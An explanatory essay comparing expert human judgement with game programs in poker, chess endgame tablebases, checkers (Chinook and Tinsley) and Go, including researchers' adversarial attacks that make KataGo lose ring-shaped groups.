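A win by Pluribus doesn't show that its donk bets were good. A direct test would compare it with a version that never makes them, but Brown and Sandholm's experiments did not include that comparison. The program's training provides some more specific evidence. After each simulated hand, the training procedure calculated how much better or worse other actions would have done and made the better ones more frequent. Pluribus still made donk bets after this training, which suggests that they worked at least against copies of itself. There is also a plausible reason to make them. A new shared card sometimes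 helps the caller's likely hands more than the opponent's. The opponent may then decline to bet, and a caller who had waited would lose the chance to bet in that round.

The same training supported another piece of folk wisdom. Pluribus at first experimented with limping, or matching the big blind instead of raising or folding, and gradually gave it up. Brown and Sandholm take this as confirmation that limping is a mistake for everyone except the player in the small blind, who has already put in half the big blind. Claudico had limped with nearly 10% of its hands, against the advice of a strategy book, quoted by Ganzfried, that "Limping is for Losers". But in a two-player game the small blind acts first, so Claudico was limping from the one seat where Pluribus's training indicated that limping could be right, and the professionals' analysis suggested that these limps had made money.

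## Chess endgames and checkers: expert judgement set against proven play

Programmers have computed the right play exactly for chess endings with few pieces and for much of checkers, so anyone with the data can check an expert's verdict on such a position. Pluribus's donk bets can't be checked this way because nobody can compute the right play for six-player poker, so their value is still open to argument.

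### Building a table backwards from checkmate

The mathematician Richard Bellman proposed the method in 1965, and Thomas Ströhlein applied it to several small endings in a 1970 thesis. Take king and queen against king. The computer first lists every possible position. Turning or reflecting the board changes nothing when there are no pawns, so it needs to consider only ten squares for the lone king. That leaves at most 60 squares for the other king and 62 for the queen:

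10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements, each with either side to move.

The computer marks every checkmate. Next it marks the positions from which the side with the queen can reach a marked position in one move, and then those in which every move by the lone king leads to a marked position. It alternates between these two steps until it finds no new positions to mark. Any position still unmarked is a draw.

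The same passes give the distance to mate, d, counted in single moves by either side. For a position s and the positions s′ one move later,

d(s) = 1 + the smallest d(s′) among the winning moves, if the winning side is to move,

d(s) = 1 + the largest d(s′), if the losing side is to move.

Captures and pawn promotions lead to a different set of pieces, so programmers build the smaller tables first. A second program then checks that each entry agrees with the entries one move away. The method uses no chess knowledge beyond the rules, so human opinions about good play can't affect the results. The number of positions limits the method, growing from about 26 billion with five pieces to 3.8 trillion with six and 424 trillion with seven.

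### Browne against the queen and rook table

One of the early tables covered king and queen against king and rook. The queen wins from all but a few positions, and against the best defence it needs at most 31 moves to capture the rook or give mate. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories gave the table to his chess program Belle and had it defend with the rook against the American grandmaster Walter Browne. DavidMMIX's *Browne v Belle* dates the games to 1978, though other accounts say 1977.

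Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Browne therefore had at least 19 moves to spare. In the first game, he stopped after 45 moves and conceded the draw. He won the second, repeatedly putting Belle in zugzwang during the last 16 moves, which means that any move Belle made would worsen its position.

Browne was right that the position was won, but he could not tell from this which moves to play. Most of his inaccuracies in the first game probably only lengthened the win, so by the strict definition they were not mistakes until they used up the fifty moves.

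Belle delayed defeat for as long as possible, which is the best defence against a perfect opponent but not necessarily against a person. In later experiments with the same ending, people made larger errors on average against a program that took account of common human rules of thumb when choosing its moves than against a standard database.

### Two bishops against a knight

Experts were wrong about the result of the ending with king and two bishops against king and knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz proposed that the defender could draw by setting up a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the attacker cannot break. Experts considered the ending generally drawn until computers solved it more than a century later. The side with the bishops wins from over 90% of positions, taking up to 66 moves to capture the knight and up to 78 to give mate.

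Such percentages count every legal position, including many in which a player can capture a piece at once, so they don't give the chance that a position from a real game is won. The tables contain a forced way through the fortress, which is better evidence against it.

Some of these wins take longer than the fifty-move rule allows. FIDE, the international chess federation, raised the limit to 75 moves for this ending and several others in 1988, then restored the fifty-move limit in 1992. Experts who called the ending drawn were wrong about perfect play, but the positions with the longest wins could still end in draws in tournaments because of the move limit.

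At the Linares tournament in 1992, Jan Timman and Jon Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to this ending. According to *A Database as a Second*, Timman prepared with published computer analysis and won. The analysis gave him winning lines to study before play resumed, as well as the proven result.

### Wins that nobody understands

Longer wins are much harder to learn from. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a position with king, rook and knight against king and two knights that White wins in 243 moves, counting only as far as a simpler won ending. Thompson and Peter Karrer calculated in 2000 that mate takes 262 moves. According to ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions*, no other arrangement of those pieces takes so long, apart from its mirror images. White wins 70% of the positions in this ending with White to move, although experts had considered it a draw.

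| Pieces | Year | Longest win found | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1991 | 243 moves | A simpler won ending |
| 7 | 2006 | 517 moves | A simpler won ending |
| 7 | 2012 | 549 moves | Mate |
| 8 | 2021 | 584 moves | A simpler won ending |

ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases* reports that, after the seven-piece results, people speculated that eight-piece endings might include wins of more than 1,000 moves. So far the search has covered only some of these endings.

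The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through Stiller's longest wins and found the moves incomprehensible. He thought a grandmaster would play these endings no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. He did not test this on any grandmasters, and it can't be true of every move. Another of Stiller's wins, 255 moves long, ends with ten moves of king and rook against king, which beginners learn early. Krabbé's remark is more plausible for the first 200 or so moves, where the pieces move around the board without visible progress.

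One of the "perfect" moves had a fault that a person could see. Near the end of the 243-move solution, White captures a knight and mates three moves later. A reader pointed out to Krabbé that a rook check would have mated one move sooner. The reader was right about the mate, but the capture was the fastest way to reach a simpler won ending, which is what Stiller's computation measured.

### The win Caruana missed

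World championship players also miss wins in less exotic endings. In game 6 of the 2018 match in London, Magnus Carlsen played White against Fabiano Caruana. The diagram shows the position after Carlsen's 68th move, with White's pieces in capitals. The three lowest rows are empty.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | · | · | · | · | · | k | · | · |
| **7** | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
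| **6** | · | · | · | · | · | p | K | · |
| **5** | · | · | · | · | · | P | b | P |
| **4** | · | · | B | n | · | · | · | · |

A computer following the game found a forced win beginning with 68...Bh4. In its main line, 69.Bd5 Ne2 70.Bf3 Ng1, Black puts the knight on the edge of the board. White's bishop can then go to g4, where it covers all three squares the knight could move to. Caruana played 68...Nf3 instead, and the players agreed a draw after move 80.

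Nobody expected a grandmaster to find the win. Kasparov, who had once suspected Deep Blue of receiving human help, said that if Caruana had played this line, people would have called for metal detectors to check him for a hidden device. The winning line traps the player's own knight, which a chess player would normally regard as a blunder, so a spectator without an engine would have had good reason to object to it.

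The position has eight pieces, one more than the complete tablebases cover, so the evaluation came from an engine's search. That evaluation is still stronger evidence than an ordinary engine score, because the engine reported a forced win and any capture leads to a position in the seven-piece tables.

### Human errors measured against perfect play

Anderson and colleagues used tablebases to measure how often strong players make mistakes, which single games like these don't show. They took about 200 million amateur games from an internet chess server and a million tournament games between the world's strongest players, and kept every position with six pieces or fewer. After they removed lost positions, 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 tournament decisions remained. They counted a move as a blunder if it was a mistake by the perfect-play definition.

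They compared three influences on the blunder rate, namely the player's rating, the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position. Their main measure of difficulty is the fraction of legal moves that are blunders, which they call the blunder potential, β. A player who chose at random would blunder with probability β. If a player is instead c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, the blunder rate is

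β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. These values give the following rates.

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateur blunder rate | Tournament blunder rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Skill reduces blunders, but the difficulty of the position can matter more. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of moves were wrong than players rated 1200 did when 30% were. Among the amateurs, an increase of 0.2 in blunder potential mattered more than a difference of 600 rating points, which gives the stronger player an expected score of about 97% against the weaker one.

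Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether a player would blunder. They used 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information given to the program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the position | 75% |
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| All of these together | 75% |

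These figures depend on how much each factor varied in the sample. The positions ranged from those with one wrong move to those with one right move, so difficulty varied widely and could have a large effect. When the researchers analyzed 25 common positions separately, which removes difficulty as a factor, predictions based on the player's rating alone were 62% accurate. The results for time come from games in which each player had only three minutes, so they are weak evidence about an expert with an hour to think.

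Players blundered more often on moves they thought about longer, presumably because they spend time when they don't know what to do. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In all the researchers' examples of this, the player to move had a forced win and could not lose, so a deliberate gamble does not explain the blunders. Stronger players may share a rule of thumb that fails in these positions, but the study did not test this.

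Most of the study concerns people choosing their own moves rather than judging someone else's, as an expert watching an engine does. An online quiz, also part of the study, comes a little closer. It showed 720 participants pairs of positions, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and asked in which of the two White had blundered. The participants were right 69% of the time and the program was right 79% of the time on the same kind of question, but the program had an advantage because its main input came from a tablebase. Nobody can count the wrong moves this way in the middle of a chess or Go game, so an observer can't use blunder potential to decide how far to trust an expert.

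### "You're going to regret that"

In checkers, an expert condemned a program's move on sight, and a later proof showed that he was right. Players move their pieces diagonally on an 8-by-8 board and must capture by jumping whenever they can. Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor, dominated the game for four decades. Published counts of his losses between 1950 and 1991 range from three to five.

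Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta began work on the program Chinook in 1989. Tinsley visited Edmonton in December 1990 to play it in an exhibition match. *CHINOOK* (Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues, 1996) reports that he won the match with one victory and 13 draws. His win came in the tenth game. In *Marion Tinsley*, Schaeffer (1996) recalls moving the piece for Chinook on its tenth move. As soon as Schaeffer let go of it, Tinsley looked up and said, "You're going to regret that."

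Schaeffer was unimpressed, since Chinook was searching twenty moves ahead and calculated that it had the advantage. Several moves later its evaluation fell to equality, then shifted in Tinsley's favour. Chinook resigned on move 36. Tinsley wrote in his notes that by move 11 he had seen to the end of the game and knew he would win. Schaeffer estimated that Chinook would have needed to search sixty moves ahead to find that its tenth move lost.

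Chinook could have made its losing mistake later in the game, so its resignation alone did not prove Tinsley right. Schaeffer and Lake (1996) describe in *Solving the Game of Checkers* how the team settled the question, after extending its endgame databases from six pieces to eight. The team began with the position at move 36, proved it lost, stored the result, and moved back to the position before it. They continued back to the tenth move, when 18 pieces were still on the board. Chinook's move there, g1 to h2, loses, while b4 to a5 draws.

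The proof shows that Tinsley's verdict was right, but it does not confirm his account of how he reached it. When Schaeffer asked him for an explanation, Tinsley would only say that he "just 'knew'" the right move. Schaeffer attributed such judgements to experience, because Tinsley had studied the game intensely and could recite games he had played in the 1940s.

Schaeffer says Tinsley was rarely wrong, but he gives no tally of Tinsley's snap judgements, and people are more likely to retell a correct one. Chinook was also still weaker than Tinsley in 1990, so he was better placed to criticise its moves than a professional is to criticise those of a superhuman Go program.

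Tinsley did make mistakes in his 1992 title match against Chinook in London, which he won by four games to two, with 33 draws. The Independent reported that in game 5 he calculated 25 moves ahead, when Chinook could manage only 20. But he lost game 8 through an oversight, and he fell behind after game 14 because he had forgotten analysis he had published 30 years earlier. According to Schaeffer's *One Jump Ahead*, he also missed a win in game 7.

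### A published proof with an error on its third move

Experts have also agreed on a wrong verdict after years of study. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes a checkers position that players called the 100-year position. It appeared in a journal in 1800 with the claim that White would win. Other players disagreed, and the argument continued for a century, with some analyses running hundreds of moves deep. In 1900 a new article persuaded the checkers community that White did win.

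In 1997 the grandmaster Don Lafferty asked Schaeffer to confirm the result. Chinook looked the position up in its database in a fraction of a second and found that it was a draw. The accepted analysis had an error on its third move that dozens of experts had missed.

Those experts weren't under the time pressure Tinsley faced, and they could check each other's work. But once they accepted the win, they had little reason to recheck the first few moves, and an error there makes the rest of a long analysis worthless.

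Most published checkers analysis seems to have been better than this. Chinook's opening library held 60,000 positions, mainly from the checkers literature, and Schaeffer and Lake report that computer checking led to hundreds of corrections and refuted some major lines. If each correction concerned one position, the error rate was below 2%. But the checking relied on Chinook's searches, which could miss errors. Chinook lost a game in the 1992 match because of a mistake in its opening library.

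### What the solution of checkers settled

In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues announced a proof that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as grandmasters had believed for decades. The researchers also compared the main lines of their proof with published human analysis and found only unimportant errors in the human work.

The proof combined two searches. Working backwards, the team calculated the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. They also searched forwards from the start until the lines of play reached those positions, which happens fairly soon because captures are compulsory. The forward search took roughly 10¹⁴ calculations, far fewer than the about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions in checkers. Discover's statement that Chinook had run through every possible board configuration is therefore wrong.

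The team could skip most positions because a proof doesn't need to examine every move by both sides. Checkers players number the dark squares from 1 to 32, and Black moves first. To show that Black can't force a win with 12-16, the researchers needed only one White reply that avoids a loss. They chose 24-19 and examined all seven of Black's next moves. One loses for Black, and none of the others wins. They could then ignore White's other replies to 12-16.

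Because of this economy, the proof gives Chinook a strategy that never loses but doesn't necessarily show how to punish an opponent's mistake. It also doesn't rank drawing moves by how difficult they make the game for the opponent. Schaeffer and Lake had dealt with that separately by having Chinook score some drawn positions slightly higher than others, which turned several of its tournament draws into wins.

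The checkers solution leaves some old expert verdicts unproved. Human analysts consider the opening 12-16 23-19 16-23 a win for Black, which would make White's 23-19 a mistake. The team's preliminary analysis gave the same result, but the researchers did not need to prove it because White could play 24-19 instead.

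## KataGo: errors in superhuman play that people can see

Marion Tinsley was still a better checkers player than Chinook when he criticized its tenth move. At its normal settings, the open-source Go engine KataGo is much stronger than any person. But since 2022, researchers have repeatedly made it lose large groups of stones in ways an amateur would avoid.

### A ring of stones

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. To predict KataGo's replies, its search used KataGo's network instead of assuming that KataGo would play like the adversary. An untrained adversary would learn little from losing every game, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and raised the level in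 steps.

The first adversary exploited a technicality to win 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so the researchers trained a new adversary, which found a weakness in KataGo's actual play.

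The new adversary leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. In this simplified example, which shows part of a board, KataGo's stones are black (●) and the adversary's are white (○).

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | · | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | · |
| **6** | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ |
| **5** | ○ | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ○ |
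| **4** | ○ | ● | ○ | · | ○ | ● | · |
| **3** | ○ | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ○ |
| **2** | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ |
| **1** | · | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | · |

The ring has one liberty left, at g4. If it is KataGo's turn, it can play d4, capturing the eight stones inside and saving the ring. If KataGo plays elsewhere, the adversary plays g4 and takes all 16 black stones. Anyone who knows the capture rule can work this out by counting. The rings in real games are less regular, but the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the trap as easy for a human to see and avoid.

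More search helped KataGo, but not enough. A visit is one simulated continuation in its tree search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the extra rule about passing in the first two rows but not in the last two. The 72% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the adversary probably won more than half the time even at ten million visits. That much search would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

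The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by steering the game towards one kind of position that KataGo misjudges. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. AlphaGo's estimate had also stayed high after its mistake in game 4 against Lee Sedol, but even professionals disagreed about the position in that game.

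Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other leading engines.

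Many players had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. It took a program to discover how to produce the error, although people could easily recognise it once it was on the board.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start 0.08% of its self-play games. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a later network that used only 32 visits. But after further training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against a network that used 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring.

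Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One of their standards was that the program should never make a game-losing blunder that a human would not make.

In the second repair, the researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary used to train it.

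The third repair tested an explanation from KataGo's main developer. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. The developer had suggested that it might therefore have learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe, one that fails for large groups. To test this, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

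| Repair | New attack | Visits by the repaired program | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
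| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to recapture, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network receives the forbidden moves as part of its input, and KataGo would gain nothing from the gift even without the rule.

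The repairs did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won most games against a quick search but very few against a longer one. Still, training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it attacked. People find the rings much alike and about equally easy to handle, but what the programs learned about one kind of ring did not carry over reliably to others.

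The transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. They haven't tested this directly.

In an August 2026 interview with Lantz, who writes a blog about games, the Go teacher Nate Morse said that the obvious ring attacks no longer work on KataGo because it has trained on those positions. He also expects that many other exploitable patterns exist, most of them harder for people to understand. This is a knowledgeable player's account, not a test. The first repair had also stopped the known attack, but a newly trained attack then succeeded.

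### Errors that only a solver finds

These attacks show how badly KataGo can play against an opponent trained to exploit it, but not how often it makes mistakes otherwise. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024), a University of Alberta thesis, measured this on late endgames that a solver can play perfectly. KataGo, using a strong network but a search of only 100 visits, had a success rate of 90.8% in matches against the solver.

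The remaining 9.2% is the share of matches in which KataGo made at least one losing move, so its error rate per move is lower. If it had a 1% chance of a losing move at each of ten turns, it would make at least one in about 9.6% of matches (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The figure also doesn't apply to whole games, because the positions came from puzzles that reward exact calculation of single points.

People find these puzzles hard too. Husna took the original positions from a book co-written by the mathematician Elwyn Berlekamp. Berlekamp once set up such an endgame and beat a Japanese champion from it, then swapped sides and won again. An expert watching KataGo lose one of these endgames would probably not see the mistake.

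More search usually helps, but Husna found positions where KataGo chose the right move after a short search and a wrong one after a longer search. Husna's thesis follows an earlier study in which Haque, Wei and Müller compared a similar chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, with endgame tablebases and found that it made mistakes even in positions with very few pieces.

Some of KataGo's misjudgements are too small to lose it a game. KataGo Opening Books' *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* describes a white reply on the small nine-by-nine board that KataGo slightly disfavours. Deeper analysis by KataGo itself suggests the move is probably as good as any other. No human observer would call KataGo's preference for another move a blunder.

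### A problem from 1713

Experts and engines both made mistakes on a famous Go problem, the 120th in the Japanese collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*. Black is to move, and the task is to find the result if both sides play perfectly. The variations include fights between huge groups with no room for error, and early choices that can still matter up to 100 moves later. People have written books about the problem without solving it.

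In 2019 the trading firm Jane Street published an account by KataGo's main developer of an attempt to train the engine on the problem. Earlier engines, including KataGo, had almost completely failed at it. They missed key moves because the shapes were so unusual, and their general training helped little in fights that required such precision. The account describes large fights and unusual shapes as known weaknesses of superhuman engines. Three years later, Wang and colleagues published an attack that involved both.

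KataGo trained for another week on 28 graphics processors. About 70% of its self-play games started from the problem, mostly from positions in people's attempted solutions or in lines that KataGo preferred. The developer did not tell it which moves people thought were best, but it still confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had discovered. It took until the last few days to find one especially strange move that human analysts already considered part of the main line.

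KataGo also found several apparent errors in human side variations, and three new moves in the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, but with the new moves, KataGo estimated that White wins by 1 or 2.

Early human study seemed to support the new moves, but nobody has proved them correct. Some of the trained KataGo's estimates still turned out to be badly wrong when the developer played the lines out, and in places it needed tens of thousands of simulations to settle on a good move. Its evaluations of the strange tactics match the conclusions people had reached. This is good evidence for those tactics because KataGo was not given those conclusions, although it did train on positions from the human analysis. Its new result has less support because it depends on KataGo's own evaluations of the kind of position where such engines had failed.

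### Shin Jinseo's match in 2026

Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026. Shin played Black and started with two stones on the board, while KataGo received only half a point of komi. Morse values this advantage at about 18 points. Shin had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the conditions were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

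The Hong Kong newspaper 信報's report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) gives Black a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game. That figure is for play between two engines, and Shin had never beaten KataGo with two stones in practice.

Move 3 of game 1, KataGo's second, was a very unusual approach to a corner, from three spaces away and on the fourth line. Shin said afterwards that it had undone all his preparation and that he had even felt like asking to start again, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. By Morse's account, Shin took the move as a sign that KataGo would try to exploit him instead of playing the best moves, so he played too cautiously, and later too aggressively.

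It is unclear whether the move was sound. Morse called it weird and extremely rare, but not a mistake. He first assumed KataGo was using its handicap mode, which makes it try bolder moves by playing as if its opponent could search less deeply. But KataGo was not using that mode, and he could not explain why it had chosen such an unlikely move. Shin's reading of the move was therefore probably wrong.

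If Black's 18-point lead was real, White's position was already lost, so the move could not be a mistake by the perfect-play definition. It could still have lost points and made a comeback harder. Shin's distress is not evidence for or against the move. The move also did not decide the game by itself. 羊城晚报 reports that Shin made no errors in the opening, though his lead shrank, and that the decisive error was his own push at move 90. KataGo punished it immediately, and the head coach of the Korean national team said that winning was now almost impossible.

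In game 2 Shin chose a long, complicated opening sequence that fills a corner and leaves less room for a comeback. He had memorised the correct replies from KataGo's own analysis. He won by 4½ points, though he thought at one stage he was losing, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). People who let KataGo run longer at home found different moves for it in the main fight. Morse was reluctant to call the moves it played mistakes, since KataGo had been losing throughout.

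Shin won game 3 by 11½ points, so he gave up only about 7 points of his initial advantage. That is slightly less than a normal komi, but Morse did not believe that Shin could have kept an even game close. Shin gave up some of those points deliberately to simplify the position, which a player can do safely only with a lead.

KataGo began each game against Shin in what was probably a lost position, so his two wins don't prove that it made any mistake. Even a perfect player would have lost if Shin had kept enough of his lead. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* still makes the result sound like a reversal of AlphaGo's victory. Pelrine's win after giving KataGo nine stones does prove that it made a mistake, because it started that game with an enormous lead.

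The match is better evidence about how large a handicap a top professional needs. Morse said that the Chinese engine Fine Art wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals, who get a minute per move. If Shin's chance had been 10% in each game, he would have won at least two of the three with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

His real chance was therefore probably higher, perhaps because of the extra time, his preparation or KataGo's settings. Three games are too few to tell which of these mattered most.

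### When "this is simply wrong" is a good objection

An expert has most reason to trust this judgement when it rests on a short sequence that anyone can check. In the diagram above, an expert can check the claim that Black must play d4 by counting one liberty and looking at one reply, without needing a better sense than KataGo's of what influence or territory is worth. If KataGo played elsewhere and showed a 99% chance of winning, the expert should trust the count over that estimate, which comes from the same network that misjudges the ring.

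The experts who objected to AlphaGo's shoulder hit had no sequence of moves showing it was a mistake, only a general principle. Morse similarly distinguishes calculation from judgment. He thinks Shin calculated sequences better than KataGo in all three games, but was less accurate at judging which of several favourable positions was best. That is one teacher's impression, but KataGo's main developer also considers long, exact tactics the weakest part of such engines.

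A tactical objection can also fail, especially if the tactic is far off. Morse once studied a KataGo self-play game and concluded that one side had overlooked a clever move about 50 moves later. The engine's records showed that it had analyzed the move. It chose that line anyway, as the most complicated way of trying to avoid a one-point loss. Morse was right that the tactic existed, but to show that the earlier choice was an error, he also needed to show that another move did better.

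Players used KataGo for about three years before anyone exploited its weakness with ring-shaped groups, so a blunder of that size must be rare in ordinary games. An expert who thinks they have seen one there should recount the liberties before announcing it. The suspicion is much more credible when the opponent has been playing strange, weak moves that lead KataGo into a huge ring or a fight over repeated positions, because researchers have shown that KataGo can fail in those situations.

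## Whether experts learned to judge machine moves

Many of the experts who misjudged an engine's move were seeing that kind of play for the first time. Since 2017, anyone has been able to run a superhuman Go engine at home and analyze any position with it. If experts misjudged the moves because they were unfamiliar, they should be better at judging them by now.

Experts could have improved at judging machine moves in different ways. A player can copy an engine's move from memory, but predicting one requires working out what the engine would choose in a new position. A player who understands a move can also say what change on the board would turn it into a mistake. Catching an engine's errors requires understanding, because a player who relies only on predicting the engine, even perfectly, will choose its blunders too.

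### A corner invasion once taught as bad

In the winter of 2016–17 an unknown program called Master played 60 online games against top professionals, including two against Ke Jie, and won them all. *The Edge of the Truth* (2017) reports that Google then confirmed Master was a new version of AlphaGo. In April 2017, Baker and Fan named an early corner invasion as one of the main novelties in AlphaGo's recent games.

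Players often claim a corner with a stone on the fourth line from both edges, such as D4. The opponent can invade at C3, the 3-3 point, and secure the corner territory at once. Players had long considered the textbook version of this invasion unsuitable for the opening, because it gives the player with the fourth-line stone too much influence. The diagram shows how that version ends, with the last four moves numbered and the stones further up the left side omitted.

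| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | · | · | · | White | · | · |
| **3** | · | · | Black | White | · | White 4 |
| **2** | · | · | Black 3 | Black 1 | White 2 | · |
| **1** | · | · | · | · | · | · |

Black's moves at D2 and C2 make the corner safe, but White's replies at E2 and F3 strengthen White's wall. AlphaGo left out all four moves, which made Black's corner slightly less secure. But Black could still escape along the left side or play the exchanges later, and White gained only moderate influence.

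The old teaching was therefore partly right, and Baker and Fan don't recommend the textbook sequence for the opening. Experts had blamed the stone at C3 for the effects of exchanges that usually followed it, but Black could omit those exchanges. Players can use this explanation because it identifies which stones make the difference, although it doesn't show that the invasion is better than other opening moves.

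Professionals quickly copied AlphaGo. By April 2017 at least one had tried its version of the invasion in an official game. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top players, had won with another of its corner sequences, which most players would have rejected because it gives the opponent a powerful wall. Zhou Ruiyang said that "no move is impossible to play anymore". A player who thinks this way will reject fewer good moves on sight but may also accept more bad ones.

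Some of the older knowledge was right. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, discovered the standard corner sequences before it came to prefer some of its own, according to The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught*.

### Explaining a move after the fact

In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan comments on a self-play game he calls "Freedom", with analysis by Gu Li and Zhou. White's move 20, an attachment in the corner, is so odd that Fan assures readers it isn't a misprint.

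Fan explained it using a method called tewari. If neither side captures anything, a Go position is the same whatever order the stones were played in. Fan took a natural continuation after move 20 and rearranged its moves so that they began with a common corner opening. In the new order, two of Black's moves were clearly in the wrong direction, and White had made no error large enough to compensate. He concluded that White had come out ahead.

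Tewari breaks an unfamiliar move into exchanges that professionals already know how to judge, so it is only as reliable as those judgments. It also covers only the continuation the analyst chose, and in the game Black answered move 20 differently. Fan says the three of them reached no "definite conclusion" about whether move 20 was good.

They spent several hours on White's move 136, which seemed to give away points. At first they thought it helped White to rescue three stones later, but then Zhou noticed a reply that killed the stones anyway. They kept looking for a reason to approve of the move and found that White would profit in the centre even without the three stones. Fan remarks elsewhere that in Go "no matter the move, there is some way to make it work". If so, finding a purpose for a move is weak evidence that the move is good.

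The three didn't defend every move. Zhou insisted he would have played differently at move 34, and Fan called White's move 126 a mistake because it was certain to lose territory. AlphaGo's estimates put White slightly behind in that part of the game, so White can't have been giving up points to protect a lead.

They were less successful at judging who was ahead. After about 80 moves, Gu and Zhou called the game "totally one-sided" in White's favour, but AlphaGo gave White only a 51.5% chance of winning. White eventually won, but only after AlphaGo's estimate had swung to 56% for Black. AlphaGo's figure could also be wrong, but the two professionals accepted it with a sigh and said they had often felt sure of a huge advantage that disappeared after a few soft moves.

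### Did professionals play better afterwards?

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, looked for a change in professional play as a whole. They collected more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game, and had KataGo evaluate every one. They scored each move as

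quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's choice − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo's choice gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 53%, the move scores 98.

Move quality changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, then rose after it. The researchers also marked the first move in each game that produced a sequence new to their records. The table gives the average quality of these new moves and of all other moves, in percentage points. Zero is the average for the other moves before AlphaGo. The figures come from the study's regression, which adjusts for differences between players and between stages of the game.

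| | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

New moves improved more than other moves but were still slightly worse. Each game has only one new move in its first 60, so the extra improvement of 0.51 points adds less than 0.01 to the overall average. There is therefore little direct support for the idea that players improved "by increasing novelty", as the title suggests, though an early new move might also have affected the moves after it.

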